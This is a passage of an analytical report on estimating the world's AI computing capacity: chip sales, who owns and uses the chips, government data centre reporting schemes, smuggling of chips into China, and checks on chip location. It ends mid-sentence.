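Chips waiting for installation are a bigger issue. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer, often a company that still has to build it into a server. The server then has to reach a data centre with enough power and cooling. CoreWeave said its hardware used to take about three months to install, but only weeks by late 2025. Overheating racks delayed many GB200 systems by months in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes an average delay of one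 quarter and concludes that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were working at the end of 2025.

Assuming the same delay between sale and installation for every chip is a simplification. Suppose cumulative sales doubled from 10 million to 20 million chips in a year. If two-thirds of chips are installed a year after sale and the rest immediately, 13.3 million are running at the end of that year. Applying a one-year delay to all of them would give only 10 million.

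The total excludes unsold chips. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales.

### Dividing the total among owners

Some chips are easy to assign to an owner. Google owned every TPU and Amazon owned every Trainium until 2026, and nearly all of Huawei's chips went to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its buyers. It does tell investors what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers, which is usually about half.

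However, that figure covers different groups of customers in different quarters. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter to January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50% to its top five customers, which also include Meta. With Meta included, the earlier share was perhaps 60%, so the five companies' share had fallen.

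Financial analysts have estimated how this revenue divides between companies. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google's parent, Alphabet, at 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta. Nvidia also sells products such as gaming cards, which hyperscalers have little use for, and data centre products made up 88% of its revenue. Microsoft's share of data centre revenue is therefore:

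19% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 21.6%

Epoch AI uses 21%. It then adjusts for the 5–10% discount that hyperscalers get on servers, because a company that pays less gets more chips for the same money. If buyers with half the market get 10% off, each of their dollars buys more than the average dollar by a factor of:

(1 − 0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 1.06

Microsoft's 21% of revenue therefore corresponds to about 22% of the chips, leaving aside those designed for China.

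Capital spending provides a rough check on estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's investment budget than in 2024, just as Meta was expanding its AI work. The researchers thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%. But when they estimated Nvidia purchases directly from Meta's and Microsoft's budgets, they got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The check can rule out large errors but not settle a difference of two or three percentage points.

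The table shows the resulting estimates for the end of 2025. The last row and the combined row for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle come from subtraction.

| Owner | H100e (millions) | 90% interval | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 | 25% |
| Meta | 2.31 | 1.87–2.84 | 12% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | about 6.9 | no figure | 35% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1.1 | no figure | just over 5% |
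| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | no figure | 3% |
| All others | about 3.3 | no figure | 17% |

Google owned the most because of its TPUs, which supplied about three-quarters of its capacity. The interval for Google's total assumes that errors in the TPU and Nvidia estimates are unrelated. If both estimates were always too high or too low together, the interval would widen to about 4.0–6.1 million.

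Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. A small part of this rise may come from incomplete data for earlier years, since the estimates leave out TPUs made before 2023, all of which belonged to Google.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put the hyperscalers' share at "over 60%" when it was first published in April 2026, but now puts it at over 70%. The likely reason is a correction on 15 April, recorded in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data. Epoch AI had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" group, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. With the inflated total, a 71% share would have been about 68%, so the correction was enough to move the share past 70%.

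Google's share will be harder to estimate for 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says that Broadcom now ships TPUs for Anthropic as well as Google. Broadcom planned to deliver one gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. Google does not own these chips. Anthropic leases much of its hardware, so the owner may be a financing company.

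### What five AI developers use

Ownership doesn't reliably show which AI developers have the most compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

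| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million thought to be working. The rest ran other cloud customers' work, advertising and recommendation systems, and smaller developers' models.

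OpenAI's figure has the best evidence. The company disclosed that its computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into H100e by assuming that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A second method divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices and gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the first result. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

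The estimate of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to its own investors. The memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI that year. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and rapid growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap. The two Amazon sites associated with Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, so the 1.19 million estimate is plausible once the TPUs and Nvidia chips Anthropic rents are included.

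For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI begins with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% were up and running:

4.98 million × 0.69 ≈ 3.4 million H100e

By Alphabet's account, about half of this went to Google Cloud, which runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers as well as renting out chips. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of Cloud's half and 57% of the half that Google kept for itself:

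0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

46% of 3.4 million ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The last two shares are largely guesswork, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. SemiAnalysis has estimated that training at DeepMind used roughly 40% of all Google's compute. If so, little of the half that Google used internally would have been left for its consumer AI products, search and advertising.

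Meta's laboratory shares the company's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory uses 52% of Meta's working chips, with an interval of 33% to 81%. The estimate is based partly on a remark on a 2025 podcast that recommendation systems took 50–60% of Meta's GPUs.

These intervals are too wide to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute, but they indicate that SpaceXAI probably had the least of the five.

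### What company totals cannot show

The 3.3 million H100e in the table's last row are more than Meta owns. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the main groups behind them: neoclouds other than CoreWeave, "sovereign AI" projects that governments support but companies mostly own, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Neoclouds may own the majority. This row would include most smaller private clusters without naming them. Tesla is an exception, because it told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. If all the rest were in clusters of 10,000 H100e, there would be more than 300 clusters.

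The named companies' shares also depend on old evidence. The analysts' estimates for Nvidia mostly date from 2024, but Nvidia sold nearly three times as much computing capacity in 2025, so Epoch AI divides most of the stock using shares it has projected forward. For AMD, the second-largest seller of general-purpose AI GPUs, Epoch AI relies mainly on one firm's estimate that Meta bought about half the units of AMD's main model in 2024 and Microsoft bought 30%.

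CoreWeave is a good example of what a little more disclosure can do. It reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The difference gives the power that each new GPU needed:

290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 GPUs ≈ 1,472 watts

Almost all of the new GPUs were H100s or H200s. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only megawatts, and Epoch AI converted them to a chip count using power per chip. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied this count by typical rents and got revenue of $4.93 billion for the year, close to the actual $5.1 billion. CoreWeave's interval of 0.81–0.87 million H100e is still probably too narrow, because it is based on the assumption that the company bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers.

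The ownership estimates don't include locations. The hyperscalers' 71% covers their data centres in Europe and Asia as well as those at home. It is close to the 75% of computing performance that Pilz and colleagues found in the United States, but this is a coincidence, since the first figure measures ownership and the second measures location. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards the cloud company that owns them, not towards China's 5%.

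### How the datasets depend on one another

Epoch AI's sales, ownership, use and site datasets may look like four separate views of the same hardware, but each borrows from the others.

| Estimate | What it takes from other Epoch AI datasets | Main outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's holdings | Capacity of Colossus 1 and 2 from the site data | SpaceX's filings |
| CoreWeave's holdings | Mix of chips from the sales data | CoreWeave's GPU counts and megawatts |
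| OpenAI's use | Mix of chips from the sales data, power per chip from the site data | OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind's use | Google's holdings from the ownership data | Alphabet's split between Cloud and other uses |
| Chips at sites with no disclosed model | The owner's recent purchases from the ownership data | Power estimates for the site |
| Coverage of the site data | World total from the sales data | None beyond the evidence for that total |

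xAI's holdings in the ownership data would match the capacity of its sites almost perfectly, but the match wouldn't confirm either figure because one is copied from the other. Similarly, if Epoch AI inferred the type of chip at a site from the owner's purchases, that site couldn't be used to confirm those purchases.

Errors can also spread from one dataset to another. The first Trainium2 estimate began in the site data, entered the sales data as 2.5 million chips and raised the world total. Because Epoch AI credits all Trainium chips to Amazon, the error would also have inflated Amazon's holdings in the ownership estimates, but an announcement by Amazon revealed it in February, two months before those estimates came out. Epoch AI could not have found the error by comparing its own datasets, since they all relied on the same initial estimate.

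Epoch AI also has a dataset on the memory and packaging that go into AI chips, but its chip counts come from the sales data. The dataset could reveal a gross overestimate of sales, for instance if the chips needed more memory than the world's suppliers had made, but not an underestimate.

The estimate that the site database covers 46% of AI compute is especially sensitive to errors in chip prices. Its denominator is the world total, which depends on those prices, so the coverage figure could be wrong even if every site estimate were right. If manufacturers had sold 20% more computing capacity than the sales data shows, the same sites would cover only 38% of the total, and the compute at unknown locations would be about 37% larger.

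## Government statistics and compulsory reporting

Governments, unlike outside researchers, can order companies to answer questions. So far they have mostly asked about electricity, and they know less about AI chips than one might expect. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, uses input data from the commercial firms Omdia, S&P Global and IDC. Outside researchers also use figures from Omdia and IDC to estimate chip purchases and China's computing capacity, so official and unofficial estimates partly share the same sources.

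### The European Union's reporting scheme

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centre operators to file annual reports since 2024. The requirement applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, according to EUDCA, the industry's European trade association. The first reports, covering 2023, were due in September 2024, and reports on each later year are due by the following 15 May. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

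A cluster of about 240 GB200-class chips, at 2.1 kilowatts each, reaches the 500-kilowatt threshold, so almost any sizeable private cluster in the EU should be in the database. Operators report on energy and sustainability, data traffic and "ICT equipment", which covers the general capacity of servers and storage. They do not have to say how many AI chips they have, which models those chips are or whose work runs on them. An official who looks up a building with 20 megawatts of IT power therefore may not learn whether it is used to train AI models or host email.

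Officials know the owner, operator and location of each data centre that reports, but the public sees only totals and averages. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and security databases, reproduces the public dashboard as it stood in April 2026. The dashboard is about energy efficiency.

Many operators have not reported at all. *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, puts participation in the first round at around 770 facilities, or about 36% of those eligible. The 87% in its title therefore describes a minority of data centres, and operators with good figures may have been more willing to report. The share of capacity covered could be higher or lower than 36%, depending on whether larger or smaller operators reported more reliably.

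Governments caused some of the gap. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, found that 21 countries had not passed the national laws required for reporting. Three had not named a representative to start the process, so operators there could not use the EU database. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes similar trouble in Ireland, where the government said it was working with the industry and the European Commission on improvements.

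The Commission now wants to use the reports to rate data centres' sustainability. A draft regulation of March 2026, summarised by the Irish law firm Philip Lee, would set up a common EU rating scheme and amend the reporting rules. The scheme would give customers more information about energy efficiency, but it would not be a register of AI compute.

### US energy surveys

The US has no equivalent of the EU scheme yet. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, started three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, and asked each to report on at least one data centre. The topics included electricity use, cooling and "server metrics". In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said it was also asking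 about on-site power generation. It planned a second round in at least three more states, followed by a compulsory national survey.

EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the new annual form, EIA-872, would cover every data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year and plans to publish only aggregate figures. It has not published the questions or said in its notice whether companies must answer, though the April letter suggests they will have to. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and EIA intends to run the first survey later that year.

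If the final form includes installed IT power, the EIA survey would give the US its first official total for it. Researchers could use that total to set an upper limit on AI compute in the country, since AI chips cannot draw more power than all computing equipment combined. AI chips' share of the total would still be unknown unless EIA asked about them separately.

Congress has also ordered better electricity statistics. In November, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would make utilities report their sales to data centres separately. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). EIA must add computing sites to Form EIA-861, its existing survey of utilities, according to a Taiwanese news report,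 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

Electricity sales figures will miss all or part of some of the largest private clusters, because utilities report only the electricity they sell and sites such as Colossus 2 and Abilene generate power on site. EIA's own survey could capture this power better if it keeps the pilots' questions about generation.

商傳媒 also reports that federal energy regulators have approved a register of large electricity users, to which utilities must report any customer drawing 50 megawatts or more. A cluster of 10,000 GB200-class chips would draw about 25 megawatts including cooling, too little to appear on the register.

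Two bills that have not become law would go further, though neither is mainly about chips. The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in October, would have EIA collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres, including who owns them. Companies that fail to report or give misleading answers could be fined up to $1 million a day (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency on the environmental footprint of AI data centres above 50 megawatts (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*).

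### The 2024 proposal to report computing clusters

The US government once planned to collect information about clusters directly. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, directing the Commerce Department to make companies report the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

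The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, published a draft rule in September 2024. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that had, or planned to acquire within six months, a cluster with machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, without sparsity. A separate part of the rule covered developers of very large models. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

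The draft did not specify a number format, so it was unclear whether Colossus 1, which opened that same month with 100,000 H100s, exceeded the threshold. The chips' combined peak was about 0.99 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, just under the threshold, and almost twice the threshold at 8 bits.

A limit fixed in operations per second also covers smaller sites as chips improve. About 25,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs would exceed the limit at 16-bit precision, and about 5,700 would at 8-bit. At Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, those clusters would need about 62 and 14 megawatts. The table converts the main thresholds into GB200-class chips, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2 where the limit applies to a whole site.

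| Scheme | Who reports | Threshold | GB200-class chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting | Data centre operators | 500 kilowatts of IT power | 240 |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Data centre companies | 1 megawatt of IT power | 480 |
| US register of large users | Utilities | 50 megawatts of demand | 20,000 |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | Companies with clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | 20,000 (8-bit) or 40,000 (16-bit) |

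The Commerce proposal had one of the highest thresholds, but it was the only one of the four schemes designed to measure computing power. It never took effect; the department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. A new order then called for a plan focused on American leadership and removing barriers to AI development, as Prabhakar and colleagues recount. No federal duty to report clusters appears to have replaced the proposal. The energy measures of 2026 cover many of the same buildings, but the government could not learn from an electricity survey how much computing a company can use to train a model.

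### China's totals in exaflops

China's government publishes a national figure for computing power, which the US and EU do not. In February 2022 it launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a programme to build eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, many in western regions with cheap land and plentiful renewable power. Horinger, where Huawei has its data centre, is one of the ten clusters. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS in the 32-bit format. One EFLOPS, or exaflop, is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

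This target covers ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers as well as AI computing, and the government wanted AI computing to make up 35% of the total. Hanso lists 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023, compared with 60 "intelligent computing centres", the Chinese term for data centres built for AI.

The number format makes an even bigger difference. ABCI 3.0, a Japanese public machine, provides a yardstick. Prabhakar and colleagues give its peak as 6.22 EFLOPS at 16 bits, from 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. That is about 1.015 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia rates the same chip at only 67 × 10¹² operations per second. The number of chips needed to reach 300 EFLOPS is therefore:

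if the figure is 16-bit: 300 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1.015 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 296,000 chips

if the figure is 32-bit: 300 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.5 million chips

Overlooking the number format could cause an error of a factor of 15. The correct reading is 32-bit, which makes China's planned total equivalent to 4.5 million H100s, but this overstates its planned AI capacity because much of the total comes from ordinary processors. The 35% meant for AI is 105 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s.

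The conversion to H100s also depends on which chips China has. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, while the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for China, is only a little over three times as fast. If H20s supplied all 105 EFLOPS, their 16-bit speed would match about 350,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, which is between this figure and the one that assumes H100s. The estimate is compatible with the target, but the range is so wide that this is weak confirmation.

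Top500 scores are 64-bit results for single machines, so they cannot be subtracted from China's official compute total to find the country's "hidden" compute. An H100-equivalent (H100e) figure normally counts only AI chips, at 8-bit precision. Converting an official total to H100e therefore requires its number format, the AI share of the total and the mix of chips.

Official capacity can also differ from capacity in use. A 2021 government plan set targets of 200 EFLOPS and 60% utilisation of data centre racks.

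### The case for compulsory cluster reporting

Most American supporters of compulsory reporting are concerned with the electricity grid. In a March 2026 letter to EIA, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for annual reports from data centres and other large users, which they considered essential for accurate grid planning (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Vindman argues that Virginians deserve to know who is building data centres near them and whether their own bills will rise. *Information is Power* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, comes closer to cluster reporting by proposing that operators also disclose the types of AI work they run.

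Another argument for compulsory reporting is that it could fill gaps in the existing evidence. Outsiders can usually only infer what a private cluster contains, and many smaller clusters leave no evidence. A company could report from its own records how many chips of each model it has, where they are and who uses them. Even if these counts were confidential, a government could use them to check outside estimates.

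### Objections

Companies have commercial reasons to object to compulsory reporting. Cloud companies and laboratories now keep their chip counts and prices secret, and a competitor could use these figures to work out a laboratory's costs or guess when it will train its next model. Confidential filing, which both EIA's plan and the Commerce proposal relied on, answers most of this objection, but it would prevent outsiders from checking the official totals.

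Security is a stronger argument against a public list than against reporting itself. A single file of addresses, owners and power supplies would be useful to a spy or saboteur. EU lawmakers accepted this concern only for defence sites, which they exempted, and the Commerce Department asked for comments on how to store companies' reports. Secrecy does little to protect the very largest sites, since anyone can buy satellite images of them, but it does more for small clusters in unmarked buildings.

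The cost of responding is a weaker objection when the questions are basic. EIA's estimate for its survey works out at 8.7 hours and about $830 per response, while the computing equipment for 10,000 GB200-class chips costs about $540 million. Industry worries more about what governments will do with the answers. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, calls EU performance standards for data centres premature and warns that they could distort the market. It also wants changes to the reporting rules and supports a gradual, evidence-based approach.

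Companies might also split clusters to stay below a threshold. The interim definition in the 2023 executive order covered only machines in a single data centre, so an owner could have avoided it by using two. The 2024 draft dropped that condition and counted machines joined by fast links, wherever they were. But an owner could then have installed slower links and upgraded them later. Based on Pilz and colleagues' figures, the upgrade would probably cost 10–20% of the cluster's price.

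A low threshold makes it much less attractive to split a cluster to avoid reporting. To keep a 100-megawatt cluster out of EIA's survey, its owner would have to split it among more than 100 separate facilities, each below 1 megawatt. Dividing it between buildings on one campus would not help, because 商傳媒 reports that EIA would count buildings with shared power and cooling as one facility. The disadvantage is that a 1-megawatt threshold covers many businesses that have nothing to do with AI, though most of them could answer "none" to a single question about AI chips.

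A legal duty also needs enforcement. In the EU's first round of reporting, nearly two-thirds of eligible data centres failed to report. Vindman's proposed fines would give American companies a strong reason to answer, but only if officials could identify those that had not. Officials might first have to use electricity records, permits or satellite images to find a private cluster in an ordinary-looking building.

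## Smuggled chips and checks on chip location

Most methods for mapping AI compute miss chips that reach China in breach of US export rules. Smugglers generally buy the chips through companies in other countries, then send them on to China. Nvidia records a sale to a server maker or a small cloud company elsewhere in Asia, and analysts who work from Nvidia's accounts credit the chips to that buyer. Their world total is still right, but they put some of the chips in the wrong country.

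The final owner of smuggled chips has good reason to stay silent and, as one expert argued during the 2023 census of cloud regions, is more likely to put them in a private cluster than in a public cloud. A satellite image may show the building, but an analyst who wrongly assumed it held Huawei chips could underestimate its computing capacity by more than half, because Nvidia's newer chips perform much more computation per watt.

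### Estimates from traders and court cases

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS relied mainly on news reports and traders' accounts. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including single orders worth $120 million and $103 million.

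The CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock claims implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on the resale market inside it.

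The first calculation starts with a list of known cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifically says that $510 million of hardware reached China, though it also alleges that most of the servers went there.

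The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. News reports say it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100e. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) mentions a federal indictment alleging that Megaspeed helped divert chips to China, which the company denies. Epoch AI's earlier estimate allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips had gone to China.

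Few of the allegations have been through a trial. The one case that Epoch AI takes from a plea deal involves only 1,776 H100s.

Epoch AI then adjusts the list for false or overstated allegations and for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version of the calculation, which assumes that half of the alleged chips reached China and that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, gives:

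282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full model gives 530,000 H100e. The detection rate affects the estimate most, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI chose 25% partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion; the rate for corporate fraud is 33%. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. In the simplified calculation, a 10% rate would give 1.4 million H100e and an 80% rate would give 176,000.

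The second calculation multiplies the number of traders in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so some traders advertise openly and talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores. Sales per trader are much less certain, with a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The result is 700,000 H100e after an allowance for chips that bypass the traders.

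| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

The second row comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Its estimate is close to Epoch AI's in number of chips but lower in H100e, because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

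The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its range for sales per trader from CNAS. Epoch AI's two calculations also share some cases, but it averages their results as if they were separate measurements. This narrows the combined interval, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

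A single large case could change these figures a lot. If another operation as big as the alleged Supermicro scheme has gone unnoticed, only the guessed detection rate allows for it. If prosecutors uncovered it, the list of known cases would grow by half, and Epoch AI's first calculation would rise from 530,000 to about 800,000 H100e at the same detection rate. It would rise less if Epoch AI took the discovery as a sign that investigators catch more smuggling than it had assumed. CNAS's estimate for 2024 is smaller, and an operation of that size, about 80,000 chips, would equal more than half of it.

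### Evidence from trade statistics

Customs records provide evidence on one smuggling route, from Malaysia to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. But the difference may include ordinary servers, and two countries' trade records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Some of the chips may also belong to cases already on Epoch AI's list, so the 180,000 can't be added to the 660,000.

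C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips. It counted only chips the records explicitly mention and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

Nvidia has more information about its customers than any outsider does, but little of it is public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority, reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could not recall how many chips the company had sold to Megaspeed. Huang also no longer denied that smuggling occurs, after saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

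### How smuggled chips compare with China's other supplies

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It attributes about 400,000 of that total to Nvidia's official sales since 2022, which leaves about 700,000, mostly from Huawei chips.

| Source of China's AI compute, end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought legally | 400,000 |
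| Chinese-designed chips, mostly Huawei's | about 700,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

On these figures, smuggled chips made up more than a third of China's AI compute, with a plausible range of one-fifth to almost three-fifths. Including them raises China's share of the world total from just over 5% to about 9%. China may have received more Nvidia compute through smuggling than through official sales. The central estimate of smuggled compute is about eight times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, yet outsiders don't know where most of the smuggled chips are.

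The comparison also depends on how many chips Huawei makes. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes 400,000 in 2025, half the number Epoch AI uses. With that figure, China's legal and domestic compute falls to roughly 835,000 H100e and the smuggled share rises to 44%. McGuire also reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips don't include these.

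Smuggling could remain important in 2026. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another US think tank, cites a forecast by IFP that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like other Blackwell chips, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Smuggling would exceed this forecast output if it continued at Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025. However, the US has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which may reduce demand for smuggled chips, and prosecutors have disrupted several large smuggling operations.

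### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without moving them to China. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. As of early 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad unless the customer was under sanctions or the use was prohibited. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a customer of Oracle's AI cloud.

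Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 10,000 Nvidia chips. The table shows where they belong on a map of compute, depending on what happens to them after the sale.

| What happens | Location | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company rents them | Malaysia | Malaysian | Malaysian |
| A Chinese company rents them | Malaysia | Malaysian | Chinese |
| Smugglers move them to China | China | Chinese | Chinese |

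Sales records show a Malaysian owner in every case. If the chips were smuggled, a map based on those records has the wrong location, owner and user. If Chinese developers use the chips remotely, the map has the right location and owner but understates how much compute those developers have.

Chinese customers could be getting more compute by renting chips remotely than by smuggling them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. If Chinese customers rented a tenth of these, they would have been using 900,000 H100e, more than the central estimate for smuggled chips.

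More rules may follow the new US limits on Chinese customers that helped to free up chips in November 2026. CFi.CN's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), a brief Chinese news item, reports that Congress's annual defence bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A government or chip vendor could check whether exported chips are where they should be by measuring how long they take to reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or two-thirds of the speed of light, which limits how far away the chip can be. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

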